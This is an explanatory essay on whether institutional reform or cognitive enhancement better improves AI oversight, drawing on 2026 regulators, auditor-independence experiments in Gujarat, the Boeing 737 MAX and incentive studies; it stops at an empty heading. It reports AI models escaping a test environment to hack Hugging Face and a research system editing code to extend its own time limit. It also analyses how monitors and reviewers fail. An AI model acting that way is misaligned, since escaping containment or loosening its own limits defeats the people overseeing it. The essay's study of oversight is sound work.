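# Choosing between institutional reform and cognitive enhancement to improve AI oversight

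## What AI overseers do and two ways to improve their work

AI oversight means checking AI systems, and the companies that build them, with the power to correct or stop them. Overseers are the people and bodies that do this, such as a company's own reviewers, outside auditors, regulators and boards of directors. Their work became more urgent in 2026 as companies gave more freedom to AI agents, which are systems that turn a goal into a plan and carry it out with software tools. In July, two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment, reached the internet through a previously unknown software flaw and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) called it the first documented case of an agent escaping its test and attacking another company's production systems.

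Oversight can fail because the overseer cannot see what is wrong, or because the overseer has reasons not to look, report or act. These failures call for different remedies. Institutional reform changes the rules, pay, appointment or protection that shape overseers' incentives, without changing their ability. Cognitive enhancement raises mental ability by biological or technical means, such as drugs, brain implants, embryo selection or gene editing. Anyone with limited money, political effort or talent to devote to better oversight has to decide how much to put into each.

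### Who oversees frontier AI at the end of 2026

Of all AI overseers, safety staff inside a frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable AI models) see the most. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* outlines a scheme in which they contain models in closed environments during research, test and monitor them while the company uses them internally, and guard against misuse after release. They can also halt training or a release if the executives agree. In September 2026 OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised concerns. According to *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026), the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar". A week earlier the company had paused training of its most advanced models. OpenAI made both decisions itself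 and could reverse them.

The company also decides who reports to whom. In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*) and said that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all report to Jain. Neither the newspaper nor OpenAI disputes that senior staff in existing teams are now responsible for separate risks.

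Outside evaluators are mostly small nonprofits, such as METR and Apollo Research. In October, Anthropic began giving a METR team employee-like access, which it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and internal tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. They may publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions of material such as customer data and details of model architecture, according to Channel NewsAsia's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. So far only METR has this status. Anthropic has created three tiers of evaluator, and those on the lowest, including the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, still need its permission to publish, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

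These terms give METR only the power to publish; it cannot halt a training run or a release. A month earlier, SE Gyges (2026) had argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR was too close to Anthropic, had too few staff and held no authority that Anthropic could not revoke. METR acknowledges strong social ties between some of its staff and employees of AI companies. The October terms address part of this criticism, since Anthropic gave up its right to block publication, but the arrangement still depends on Anthropic's consent.

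In the United States, government testers also depend on companies' consent. Companies can choose whether to give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the testing framework is confidential and that neither side has to publish results or say who took part. The government's testing body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), is part of the Commerce Department and receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. It has no permanent head and has stopped publishing its research, and officials recently asked its staff to report informally to a White House office, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Some critics fear that the White House will soften the centre's findings, while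 others expect the move to bring it prominence and money.

The European Union's AI Office, part of the European Commission, is a full regulator. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models, order corrective measures and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026). In extreme cases the Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and it is building its own secure test environments, as etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports. It sent its first binding requests for information on 29 August. In one set, it asked developers about security, independent evaluations and the monitoring of models already on the market, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The unit with these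 powers had 36 people when the powers took effect. The think tank Pour Demain had recommended at least 160 supervisory staff by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

A company's board can in principle stop anything the company does, since it can replace the chief executive, but it mostly sees what management shows it. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) draws on management research by Cullen and Brennan, who distinguish control (the capacity to start, constrain or end an action) from monitoring and oversight, and find that boards cannot do all three.

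### The oversight chain

For any of these overseers to prevent harm, someone must detect the problem, someone must report it truthfully, and someone must act on the report. Together these steps form the oversight chain, and the chance that the whole chain holds is a product of probabilities:

P(success) = P(detect) × P(report | detect) × P(act | report)

The upright bar means "given". P(report | detect) is the probability that an overseer who has found a problem reports it truthfully, and P(act | report) is the probability that someone with the power to intervene does so after a truthful report. Because the probabilities are multiplied, the chance of success cannot exceed the smallest of them. If companies act on one truthful report in five, better detection cannot raise the chance of success above 20 per cent. The binding constraint is the step whose improvement would raise the chance of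 success most. The steps also affect one another. An inspector who expects superiors to suppress a finding has little reason to search hard for it, so improving reporting or action may also improve detection.

Detection depends on ability, attention and access. In 2024, the company Sakana AI was testing a system that automates scientific research, with a limit on how long each experiment could run. When experiments exceeded the limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit, when it should have tried to shorten the run. Passi and Singh use this episode in *The Oversight Fallacy* to show how an agent can reach a result by bypassing a constraint. A reviewer who receives only the final result will probably miss this. To catch it, the reviewer needs the record of what the system did (access), the time and vigilance to read it (attention), and enough understanding to recognise the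 edit as a violation (ability).

Manheim and Homewood hold that ability in this sense generally requires an overseer to understand a system's inputs, outputs and components, how the parts interact and how the whole responds to change. An audit of past logs is useful only if it can identify what happened. Instruments can supply part of this understanding, much as a speedometer shows a driver the car's speed more accurately than the eye can judge it.

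Overseers can run short of attention even when they have broad access. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said of METR's six researchers, "Employee-level access means employee-level volume." Krell expects such a team to spend most of its capacity keeping up with internal documents and to leave some unread. Better systems may worsen the problem. Passi and Singh point out that highly reliable agents can be harder to oversee than unreliable ones because people grow complacent.

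Even able and attentive overseers fail when they lack access. Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's rapporteur for the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. EU officials would not have learned of the attack any sooner if they had been more intelligent.

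The reporting step depends on what happens to people who speak up. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were really dismissed for how they had communicated with third-party evaluators, and Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputes that account, according to a CNBC report republished by Formosa Deportiva as *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. Even if OpenAI is right about the dismissals, such fear lowers P(report | detect) among the remaining employees.

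Overseers need authority to act on the problems they find. Passi and Singh, who did fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, list four components of effective oversight of AI agents: knowledge of the system, observation of what it does, control over it and timely intervention. They warn that organisations often make people responsible for an agent without giving them the authority or resources to supervise it. Government overseers also differ in how much authority they have. If CAISSI and the AI Office found the same dangerous flaw in a model, the AI Office could order a correction, but CAISSI, under the voluntary scheme, would have to rely on the company or the White House to respond.

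### Competence, incentives and Laux's six principles

In *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, the legal scholar Laux (2023) sorts the reasons human overseers fail into two groups. The first, lack of competence, includes missing skills and training as well as errors of judgement such as automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. The second, wrong incentives, includes financial interest and an auditor's hope of being hired again, but also lack of time and boredom. The oversight chain instead counts lack of time and boredom under attention, which is part of detection.

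Laux also separates first-degree overseers, who influence a decision as it is made (a doctor weighing an AI's diagnosis, say), from second-degree overseers, who review and correct afterwards. Auditors belong to the second group. For both groups Laux proposes to start from the assumption that overseers may fail, and to design their roles accordingly. The idea comes from the sociologist Piotr Sztompka, who argued that democracies earn trust by building distrust into their institutions. Laux condenses Sztompka's twelve democratic principles into six:

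- **Justification.** Whoever sets up human oversight should show that it works. Laux takes up a proposal by Ben Green that public bodies justify their use of an algorithm in writing and back the planned oversight with evidence, from experiments if need be.
- **Periodical mandates.** Auditors should rotate, so that the companies they check cannot capture them. The price is experience, and Laux therefore suggests combining some rotation with a minimum standard of competence.
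- **Collective decisions.** Several people are harder to corrupt than one, and diverse groups may under favourable conditions outperform experts. Groups can also amplify their members' errors, and a pair is almost always too small for its members' mistakes to cancel out.
- **Limited competence of institutions.** "Competence" here means legal remit. No single body should monopolise oversight; several bodies of comparable technical skill should check one another.
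- **Justiciability and accountability.** People whom a decision harms should be able to challenge it in court or on appeal, and overseers who fail through intent or negligence could face liability.
- **Transparency.** The public should learn whether a human was really involved, whether the overseers themselves relied on AI, and how well they performed in tests.

Laux then estimates how each principle would affect each kind of failure. For second-degree overseers the expected effects are these:

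| Principle | On lack of competence | On wrong incentives |
|---|---|---|
| Justification | Positive | Positive |
| Periodical mandates | Negative, highly uncertain | Positive |
| Collective decisions | Positive, highly uncertain | Positive |
| Limited competence of institutions | Positive, highly uncertain | Positive |
| Justiciability and accountability | Positive | Positive |
| Transparency | Positive | Positive |

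Laux reached these expectations by argument, without measurement, and mainly with public institutions in mind. They suggest that institutional design fixes bad incentives more reliably than missing competence, and that one popular reform may make competence worse. The remaining gap does not necessarily call for cognitive enhancement, because Laux's definition of competence includes training and professional knowledge, which an agency can get by teaching its staff or hiring people who already have them.

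### The options and the decision

This comparison covers five institutional fixes. Independence separates an overseer's pay and appointment from the company under review, which mainly improves truthful reporting. Adversarial audits mainly improve detection. They assign people to find failures and reward them for it, whereas ordinary audits confirm compliance. Whistleblower protection shields insiders who disclose dangers, which makes reports more likely. Liability makes companies or auditors pay for harm. It mainly affects the last step, because ignoring a warning can then cost them money. Staff rotation moves inspectors and auditors on before they grow close to the people they check, which also supports truthful reporting. Cognitive enhancement improves detection by raising overseers' ability. It might also stretch their attention somewhat, if abler people read faster, but it doesn't give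 them access to hidden records.

People facing this choice have different resources. A funder can pay evaluators' salaries or fund biology research. A legislator can put political effort into a bill on auditor independence, but that leaves less for everything else, including any bill to support or permit enhancement. The head of a small agency mainly controls staff and their time, and can change how inspectors rotate fairly soon. Until someone else develops an enhancement that works, though, the agency head can raise inspectors' ability only through training and recruitment.

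Institutional fixes need no scientific breakthrough, and much of what went wrong in 2026 looks like a problem of access, authority or fear. But legislatures or the companies themselves must agree to these fixes, and protecting people who report problems does little good if nobody understands the system well enough to find any. Cognitive enhancement could help overseers detect problems, which must happen before anyone can act on them. If AI systems become too complex for any present overseer to follow, even honest and well-protected people will report that all is well. Enhanced overseers, however, could not prevent harm if they were afraid to report what they found. No method yet delivers strong enhancement, meaning people at or beyond the level of the most capable people alive today, and embryo selection could not supply overseers until the children had grown up. How much that delay matters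 depends on timelines, the estimates of how many years remain until AI is so capable that failed oversight could be catastrophic.

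## Finding out whether ability or incentives limit an overseer

Whether an overseer misses a dangerous flaw or notices it and keeps quiet, nobody is warned. Three tests help to tell these cases apart. The first, which requires good records, is to sort past failures by the step at which oversight failed. The second is to change the overseers' incentives while keeping the same people. The third is to keep the incentives the same and bring in abler people or better tools. It makes sense to start with the records, because reading them takes little effort, and to test ability last, because abler people are hard to find.

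### Sorting past failures

An investigator sorts a failure by establishing who knew of the problem, when they knew and whom they told. If nobody recognised the problem, the failure counts as "not seen". If someone recognised it but did not report it truthfully, the failure counts as "seen but not reported". If a truthful report reached someone with the power to intervene who did nothing, the failure counts as "reported but not acted on".

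The certification of the Boeing 737 MAX left a public record detailed enough to help determine whether ability or incentives limited the overseer, which few failures of AI oversight have done. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, certified the passenger jet in March 2017. Two of the jets crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Larger engines had made the MAX unstable in some situations, so Boeing added MCAS, software that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. A single faulty sensor could trigger MCAS repeatedly. The main congressional account is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). It draws on an 18-month investigation, an estimated 600,000 pages of records and two dozen interviews.

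Boeing's engineers missed some of the danger. They assumed that pilots who had never heard of MCAS would treat a malfunction as a familiar problem and correct it within about four seconds. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure also found that the chief project engineer approved MCAS without fully understanding it, and that oversight of the system was fragmented.

Boeing also did not tell the FAA that, in a simulator in 2012, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS and judged the outcome catastrophic. When it discovered that an alert for conflicting sensor readings did not work on most of the fleet, it told neither the FAA nor the airlines until after the first crash. The people best placed to speak up were Boeing employees whom the FAA had authorised to do certification work on its behalf. Fierce Electronics' *Boeing allowed “culture of concealment”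 in 737 MAX design, report says* reports that the committee's preliminary findings described their position as an inherent conflict of interest.

Other warnings reached people who could have acted. AirInsight (2020) reports that Boeing dismissed or inadequately addressed its own staff's concerns about MCAS. According to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX crashes* (2020), FAA managers overruled their technical experts at Boeing's behest. One of these disputes, however, concerned rudder cables, which played no part in the crashes. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime unless Boeing fixed MCAS. The agency told pilots how to handle a malfunction and let the aircraft keep flying until the second crash.

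JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists the five factors the committee blamed: production pressure, faulty design and performance assumptions, a culture of concealment, conflicts of interest among the FAA's representatives inside Boeing, and Boeing's influence over the FAA. Only the faulty assumptions are mainly a matter of ability. On this evidence, the main limit on oversight was the failure to report problems and act on them. A more intelligent FAA engineer might have asked why one sensor could trigger MCAS, but could not have read a test result that Boeing withheld.

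Whether a failure counts as one of ability or incentives depends on whose knowledge the investigator considers. The FAA had not seen the ten-second test, but Boeing had seen it and not reported it. An investigator who looks only at the regulator will therefore blame too many failures on ability. The investigator can avoid this by tracing each piece of information to the step where it stopped and classifying the failure under that step.

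Surviving documents can bias the count the other way. Inquiries tend to find failures of incentive because a suppressed warning leaves emails and test reports, while a danger nobody thought of leaves no record. Testimony partly offsets this, since witnesses usually find it easier to admit that they misunderstood something than that they concealed it.

Incentives may cause even a failure that nobody saw. Boeing wanted airlines to be able to retrain 737 pilots for the MAX without simulator sessions, which made the aircraft cheaper to adopt. An engineer who doubted that untrained pilots could cope with MCAS would have threatened that selling point. People in that position have good reason not to examine a convenient assumption closely, and an experiment can show how hard they looked, which records rarely do.

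### Changing incentives and keeping the people

An agency can test whether incentives limit its reviewers by offering half of them, chosen at random, a much larger reward for catching errors. If they then catch many more errors than the other half, weak incentives had been holding them back. If they work harder but catch no more, they probably lack the ability, information or tools. Experimenters can also remove a bad incentive instead of adding a good one, as researchers did with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India.

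In *Cognitive Biases*, Enke, Gneezy and colleagues ran a test of this kind on 1,236 university students in Nairobi. The students worked on problems known to produce systematic mistakes. Some could earn a standard bonus of $1.30 for a correct answer, and others could earn $130, more than the median student's monthly income.

One of the problems concerned a cancer test. Of every 1,000 women, 10 have the disease, and 8 of those 10 test positive. So do 95 of the 990 healthy women. The probability that a woman who tests positive has the disease is therefore 8/(8 + 95), or about 7.8 per cent, but most people guess far higher because they neglect how rare the disease is. Anyone who reads alerts from an AI monitor faces the same problem when real violations are rare.

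Another problem was more like an audit. The students saw four cards and a rule, such as "every card with an even number on one side is green on the other", and had to turn over only the cards that could reveal a violation. The right choices are the even number and the card that is not green. Many people turn over the green card, which can't break the rule. The third kind of problem was the Cognitive Reflection Test, which consists of short questions with a tempting wrong answer. The table gives the results for both levels of stakes.

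| Task | Extra time at the high stake | Correct at the standard stake | Correct at the high stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive Reflection Test | 35% | 38% | 48% |
| Cancer test and a similar problem, in probabilities | 47% | 11% | 8% |
| The same problems, in numbers of people | 52% | 25% | 32% |
| Cards with numbers and colours | 30% | 19% | 14% |
| Cards about drinkers' ages in a bar | 28% | 59% | 62% |

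Across all tasks, including one on how irrelevant numbers sway estimates, the students spent about 40 per cent more time when the stakes were high. They did significantly better only on the Cognitive Reflection Test. For the two most abstract tasks, Enke and colleagues could rule out an improvement of more than 3 or 4 percentage points. An extra minute on a problem was associated with only about a one percentage point higher chance of solving it. Enke and colleagues infer that solving most of these problems requires looking at them in the right way, which effort alone does not make people do.

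Experts had expected higher pay to improve performance more than it did. Before seeing the results, 68 economists and graduate-trained students predicted that performance would improve by about 25 per cent when pay rose from nothing to the standard bonus, and by another 25 per cent when the bonus rose a hundredfold.

Colin Camerer and Robin Hogarth had reached a similar conclusion in a 1999 review of 74 experiments with different levels of pay. Most often, higher pay did not change average performance. It helped mainly in judgement tasks where extra effort yields better answers. Enke and colleagues quote them as writing that "no replicated study has made rationality violations disappear purely by raising incentives". Camerer and Hogarth compared skill to capital and effort to labour, since more labour achieves little without the right equipment.

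Both works support the view that ability limits detection, at least for hard problems and over short periods. The Nairobi students had no colleagues to consult and no time to study, whereas an auditor who stood to gain a month's income from every correct answer could take a statistics course or hire someone who had. An hour-long test will therefore make incentives look weaker than they are. The students also had no reason to hide a correct answer, so the experiment bears only on detection and gives no grounds to doubt that better incentives would make reports more truthful.

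### Paying for vigilance when errors are rare

Paying for accuracy has a further weakness when people check the work of AI, because motivating them costs more as the AI becomes more reliable. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School call this the human-AI contracting paradox, according to Knowledge at Wharton.

A simple calculation shows why. Let c be what it costs a checker, in time and effort, to examine one output. Let e be the share of outputs that contain an error, and d the share of those errors that a careful checker finds. The company pays a bonus b for each error caught. Someone who examines an output has a chance of e × d of earning the bonus, so examining it is worthwhile only if e × d × b is at least c. In other words:

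b ≥ c / (e × d)

If a check costs $2, 5 per cent of outputs contain errors and a careful checker finds 80 per cent of them, the bonus for finding an error must be at least $50. If the error rate falls a hundredfold, to 0.05 per cent, the bonus must rise to $5,000. The company still pays only about $2 per check on average, but it needs 2,500 checks to find one error instead of 25.

Many employers can see only whether the final answer is right, not who caught which error. Paying for each right answer costs them far more. Checking raises the chance of a right answer by e × d, so the reward must again be at least c / (e × d), but the employer now owes it for nearly every output, including all those the AI got right without help. In the example, the employer would have to pay almost $5,000 for $2 worth of work.

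More ingenious pay schemes do not remove the problem. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) proves that if pay depends linearly on the number of right answers, the expected payment needed to sustain a given level of effort grows at least in proportion to 1/e. Nonlinear schemes, such as a prize for a high overall score, have a lower minimum payment. For checkers who do not mind risk, it grows only with the logarithm of 1/e, but it still rises without limit as e approaches zero. The proof also covers random spot checks and comparisons with other checkers' answers. In all of these schemes, a lazy checker who accepts whatever the AI produced will almost always be right.

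According to Knowledge at Wharton, a rational firm may respond by adopting AI more slowly, relying on the AI alone and accepting occasional failures, or choosing a less reliable system that keeps people alert. The second option is alarming for AI oversight because a rare error could be catastrophic.

The employer can avoid this problem with seeded faults, which are errors planted in a small share of the outputs, by paying the bonus only when a checker catches one of them. If s is the share of outputs with a planted error, the bonus must be at least c / (s × d). With one planted error in every 20 outputs, the minimum bonus in the earlier example is again $50, and it stays the same as the AI's own errors become rarer. The checker can't tell in advance which outputs contain a planted error, so it is worth checking each one properly.

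Yin and colleagues suggest that an employer can seed faults by altering correct AI outputs, which is easy to do in large numbers, or by reusing real mistakes caught in the past, which are more realistic but limited in supply. In calculations with data from an opinion survey and from protein research, their full method, which also chose which items to send to human checkers, matched the statistical precision of standard methods for 70 to 80 per cent less money. Those savings depend on an assumed formula for how checkers respond to pay, and the calculations did not establish whether real checkers would respond that way.

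Seeded faults also make it practical to measure how incentives affect reviewers. At an error rate of 0.05 per cent, a reviewer who examines 1,000 outputs will probably encounter no errors, so the employer learns nothing about how carefully the reviewer looked. If one output in 20 contains a seeded fault, the same reviewer will encounter about 50, and the employer can compare catch rates with and without a large bonus.

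Planted faults that look artificial make reviewers seem better than they are, because reviewers learn to recognise them and check everything else less carefully. A more serious problem is that a reviewer risks nothing by reporting a planted fault, since the employer wants to hear about it and rewards the report. Reporting a real fault may delay a product or embarrass a superior, so a reviewer who finds every planted fault may still keep quiet about a real one. Planted faults can therefore show that reviewers detect faults even when they don't report the real ones they find.

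### Changing ability and keeping the incentives

The remaining test gives the same material to reviewers of different ability who have the same pay, manager and protection. If the more able reviewers find much more, ability was a limit. Keeping everything else equal is hard, however. An outside specialist may report more than the regular staff because they know more, or because they can raise awkward findings without risking their career.

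Experiments with AI judges avoid this difficulty, because a researcher can replace one model with another without changing the task. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) applies this method to judging which proposals for safety research are worth pursuing, a skill that AI oversight needs. A model wrote 135 proposals. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs, then revised their scores. The benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals that a researcher had scored at least two points apart with strong confidence. The models had to pick the proposal that the researcher preferred.

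The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' labels 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Nearly all the other models were statistically indistinguishable from chance. Baig and colleagues estimated 77 per cent for human experts by comparing the labels with scores given by researchers outside the original discussion. A more conventional comparison gave 83 per cent but covered only 50 of the pairs.

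Models that led general benchmarks, among them Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, did no better than chance on this task. The evidence is thin, since each model's score has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, and people may differ from models. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that whoever reasons best in general will also judge safety work best.

Low effort can look like low ability. Fable 5 scored 48 per cent when Baig and colleagues set it to think briefly and 60 per cent at its maximum setting, with the same knowledge in both cases. Someone who had seen only the lower score would have concluded that the model could not do the task and looked for a replacement. Fable 5 was the only model that improved with more thinking in both of the formats tested, so a lack of effort is less likely to explain the other models' scores. Low effort may also have affected the human scores.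 A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* calculated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and doubted that either the people or the models had had enough resources to form a considered opinion. An ability test should therefore include a condition with ample time and reward.

A judge's accuracy also depends on what it is shown. The models were instructed not to dwell on how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, but they did so anyway. When Baig and colleagues removed this distraction by hiding the question, the models' accuracy on 18 affected pairs rose by 17 percentage points without any change in their ability.

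The human researchers at first agreed with one another 53 per cent of the time. After discussion, judgements in which the researcher reported strong confidence matched those of outside colleagues 68 per cent of the time, but agreement across all levels of confidence was 49 per cent. Discussion and confidence ratings together helped to identify which judgements deserved trust, though discussion did not make the researchers better judges overall. An agency can adopt this procedure without hiring anyone. In 17 per cent of disagreements one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9 per cent one did not know of relevant earlier work. Closer attention or more reading would help in those cases. But 23 per cent of disagreements came from different expectations about how techniques or future AI systems would behave, which nobody could yet check.

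TASTE has a more basic limitation for very able overseers. It measures agreement with ten researchers, because nobody knows which proposals would have worked. A judge better than all ten would lose points for disagreeing with them where they were wrong. Tests of this kind can show that someone falls short of present experts, but not that someone surpasses them. Seeded faults are better suited to showing who surpasses them, because whoever planted the faults knows the right answer.

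Employers can also raise ability by giving people better tools. Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn't Automatically Make AI Better* describes a study by Alex Moehring and collaborators of several hundred professional radiologists, some of whom used an AI diagnostic system. The system alone outperformed about three-quarters of them, yet the radiologists who had it did no better on average than those who did not. They gave its predictions too little weight, and treated those predictions and their own judgments as independent evidence although both came largely from the same information. A test of whether a tool raises ability should therefore measure how well people perform with it, since the tool's performance alone may be a poor guide.

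Finally, ability changes over time, partly because of how an institution divides the work. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion article, argues that overseers keep their competence through practice, and that AI is taking the practice away. A lawyer who has spent two years reviewing contracts drafted by AI may lose the feel for what a draft has left out. *The Institutional Window* (2026) contains a mathematical model of this process. People gain skill when they work on cases where the AI fails and lose it on cases that they hand over. Let G be the skill gained from each such failure, L the skill lost with each case handed over, e again the AI's error rate, and h the share of cases that people work on themselves. Skill holds steady when gains equal losses, that is, when G × e × h = L × (1 − h), which gives:

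h = L / (G × e + L)

If diagnosing one failure builds ten times as much skill as delegating one case erodes, people must handle half of all cases themselves to maintain their skill when the AI errs 10 per cent of the time, and 91 per cent when it errs 1 per cent of the time. The model's estimate for radiology is also more than nine cases in ten. People might also learn from checking correct outputs, which would lower these shares, but the required share would still rise as the AI improved unless checking a correct output taught as much as diagnosing a failure. The model does not establish how fast real overseers lose their skill.

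A poor result on an ability test may reflect how an agency has organised its reviewers' work. Before concluding that the reviewers are not able enough, the agency can have some of them work without AI for a few months and then repeat the test with fresh seeded faults. If their catch rate recovers, the agency needs to change its work schedule and can keep its staff.

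## Making auditors independent of the companies they check

When a company chooses and pays its own auditor, the auditor has a reason to be lenient. Auditors who report bad news may lose the client, and a reputation for leniency attracts new ones. This incentive works without a bribe and can sway even auditors who believe they are being fair. Accountants, credit rating agencies and inspectors of food and timber commonly work under this arrangement. When Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested an alternative in the Indian state of Gujarat (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013), they knew of no reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed the usual arrangement.

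### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In 1995 farmers in Gujarat sued the state government over industrial waste in an irrigation canal, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019). The Gujarat High Court ordered heavily polluting plants to commission a yearly audit. (3ie funds evaluations of development programmes, including this audit scheme.) Private firms audited most of these plants. Their staff visited each plant for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the waste water and chimney gases, and sent a report to the plant and to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, the state regulator.

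The scheme already had safeguards, but each plant hired and paid its own auditor. Each four-person audit team had to hold degrees in environmental engineering, chemical engineering, chemistry and biology, and needed a new certificate every two years. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the board could remove auditors who filed false reports from its list.

Audit prices were low enough to suggest that many auditors were not doing the work. A proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees ($800), but plants paid 24,000 on average, and auditors and plants said a report could cost as little as 10,000. The board trusted the reports so little that it barely reviewed them. Industry representatives asked the court to abolish the scheme, arguing that the board never followed up.

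### The experiment

The experiment covered all 473 plants subject to private audits in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. Working with the board, Duflo and colleagues placed 233 of them at random in a reformed system for two years, 2009 and 2010, and left the other 240 under the old one. The reform had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
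2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees ($900), enough for a proper audit and a small profit.
3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, typically within two weeks. Auditors knew how likely these back-checks were, but the visits were unannounced.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks.

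For the accuracy pay, the researchers scored each pollutant as follows:

score = (auditor's reading − back-check reading) / standard deviation of back-check readings

The standard deviation measures how widely readings vary, and dividing by it puts different pollutants on one scale. A score of zero means a perfect match, and a negative score means the auditor reported less pollution than the college found. After averaging the scores, the researchers kept average pay at 45,000 rupees per audit but paid the most accurate half of auditors 52,500, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

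Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made unannounced back-checks at plants under the old system, which allowed a direct comparison. The table gives the results, including those for particulates, the fine soot and dust in chimney gases.

| Share of readings | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| All pollutants: within the limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| All pollutants: within the limit, according to back-checks | 56% | 62% |
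| Particulates: between 75% and 100% of the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particulates: between 75% and 100% of the limit, according to back-checks | 19% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported 29 per cent of readings as within the limit. The reform cut this share by 23 percentage points, or about 80 per cent. In back-checks, 44 per cent of readings under the old system were above the limit, but auditors reported only 16 per cent as too high, so they disclosed roughly one violation in three. Under the reform they disclosed more than four in five. These disclosure rates combine two steps of the oversight chain, detection and truthful reporting, because some auditors lied about their measurements and others probably never took them.

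Nine audit firms in the first year and 15 in the second worked under both systems at the same time, so the reform did not replace worse auditors with better ones. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's readings under the two systems and found they were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at plants under the reformed system. A stricter comparison, which measures each firm's reports against back-checks, points the same way, but it uses far fewer readings and its result could be due to chance.

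Plants under the reformed audit system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other plants. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by J-PAL, the researchers' own network, gives the fall as 28 per cent. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of the difference. When Duflo and colleagues capped the highest 1 per cent of readings, the estimate fell to 0.11.

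Only the dirtiest plants cut their pollution, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The board's penalties probably explain why. It threatened closure or cut off the electricity in fewer than 10 per cent of cases for readings below one and a half times the limit, but in more than 70 per cent for readings over ten times the limit. Truthful reports reduced pollution where a plant could expect the board to act on them. An AI auditor's findings would probably have less effect if they went to a body without the power to intervene.

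### Why the four parts belong together

Every reformed plant received the whole package, so the experiment does not show how much each part contributed. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test the parts separately, and they doubted that some parts would work alone. Without back-checks, auditors could take the higher pay and keep reporting whatever suited the plant. If plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still help auditors win work, even with back-checks. Random assignment would achieve little if the fee did not cover the cost of measuring.

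Two findings suggest that accuracy pay and checking each had some effect. Reported pollution at reformed plants rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation when accuracy pay began. Auditors also became more accurate at plants under the old system soon after a back-check at one of their clients, presumably because they realised they might be checked there too. Neither comparison was randomised, so both are weaker evidence than the main results.

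Part of the improvement may also have come from paying auditors for measurements that nobody had paid for before. Duflo and colleagues estimate that measuring properly cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more than skipping the measurements, while average pay rose by 21,000. They tentatively put the full cost of the reform, including what plants spent on cutting pollution, at about $1,300 per plant and the benefits at $7,300.

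The experiment is strong evidence that incentives alone can cause a large failure, because the auditors had the same degrees under both systems. But measuring waste water is routine work that any of them could do, while auditors of frontier AI often look for flaws that nobody yet knows how to measure. Independence would make AI auditors more willing to report such flaws and probably more willing to search for them, but they would still need to know what to look for.

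### What Gujarat kept

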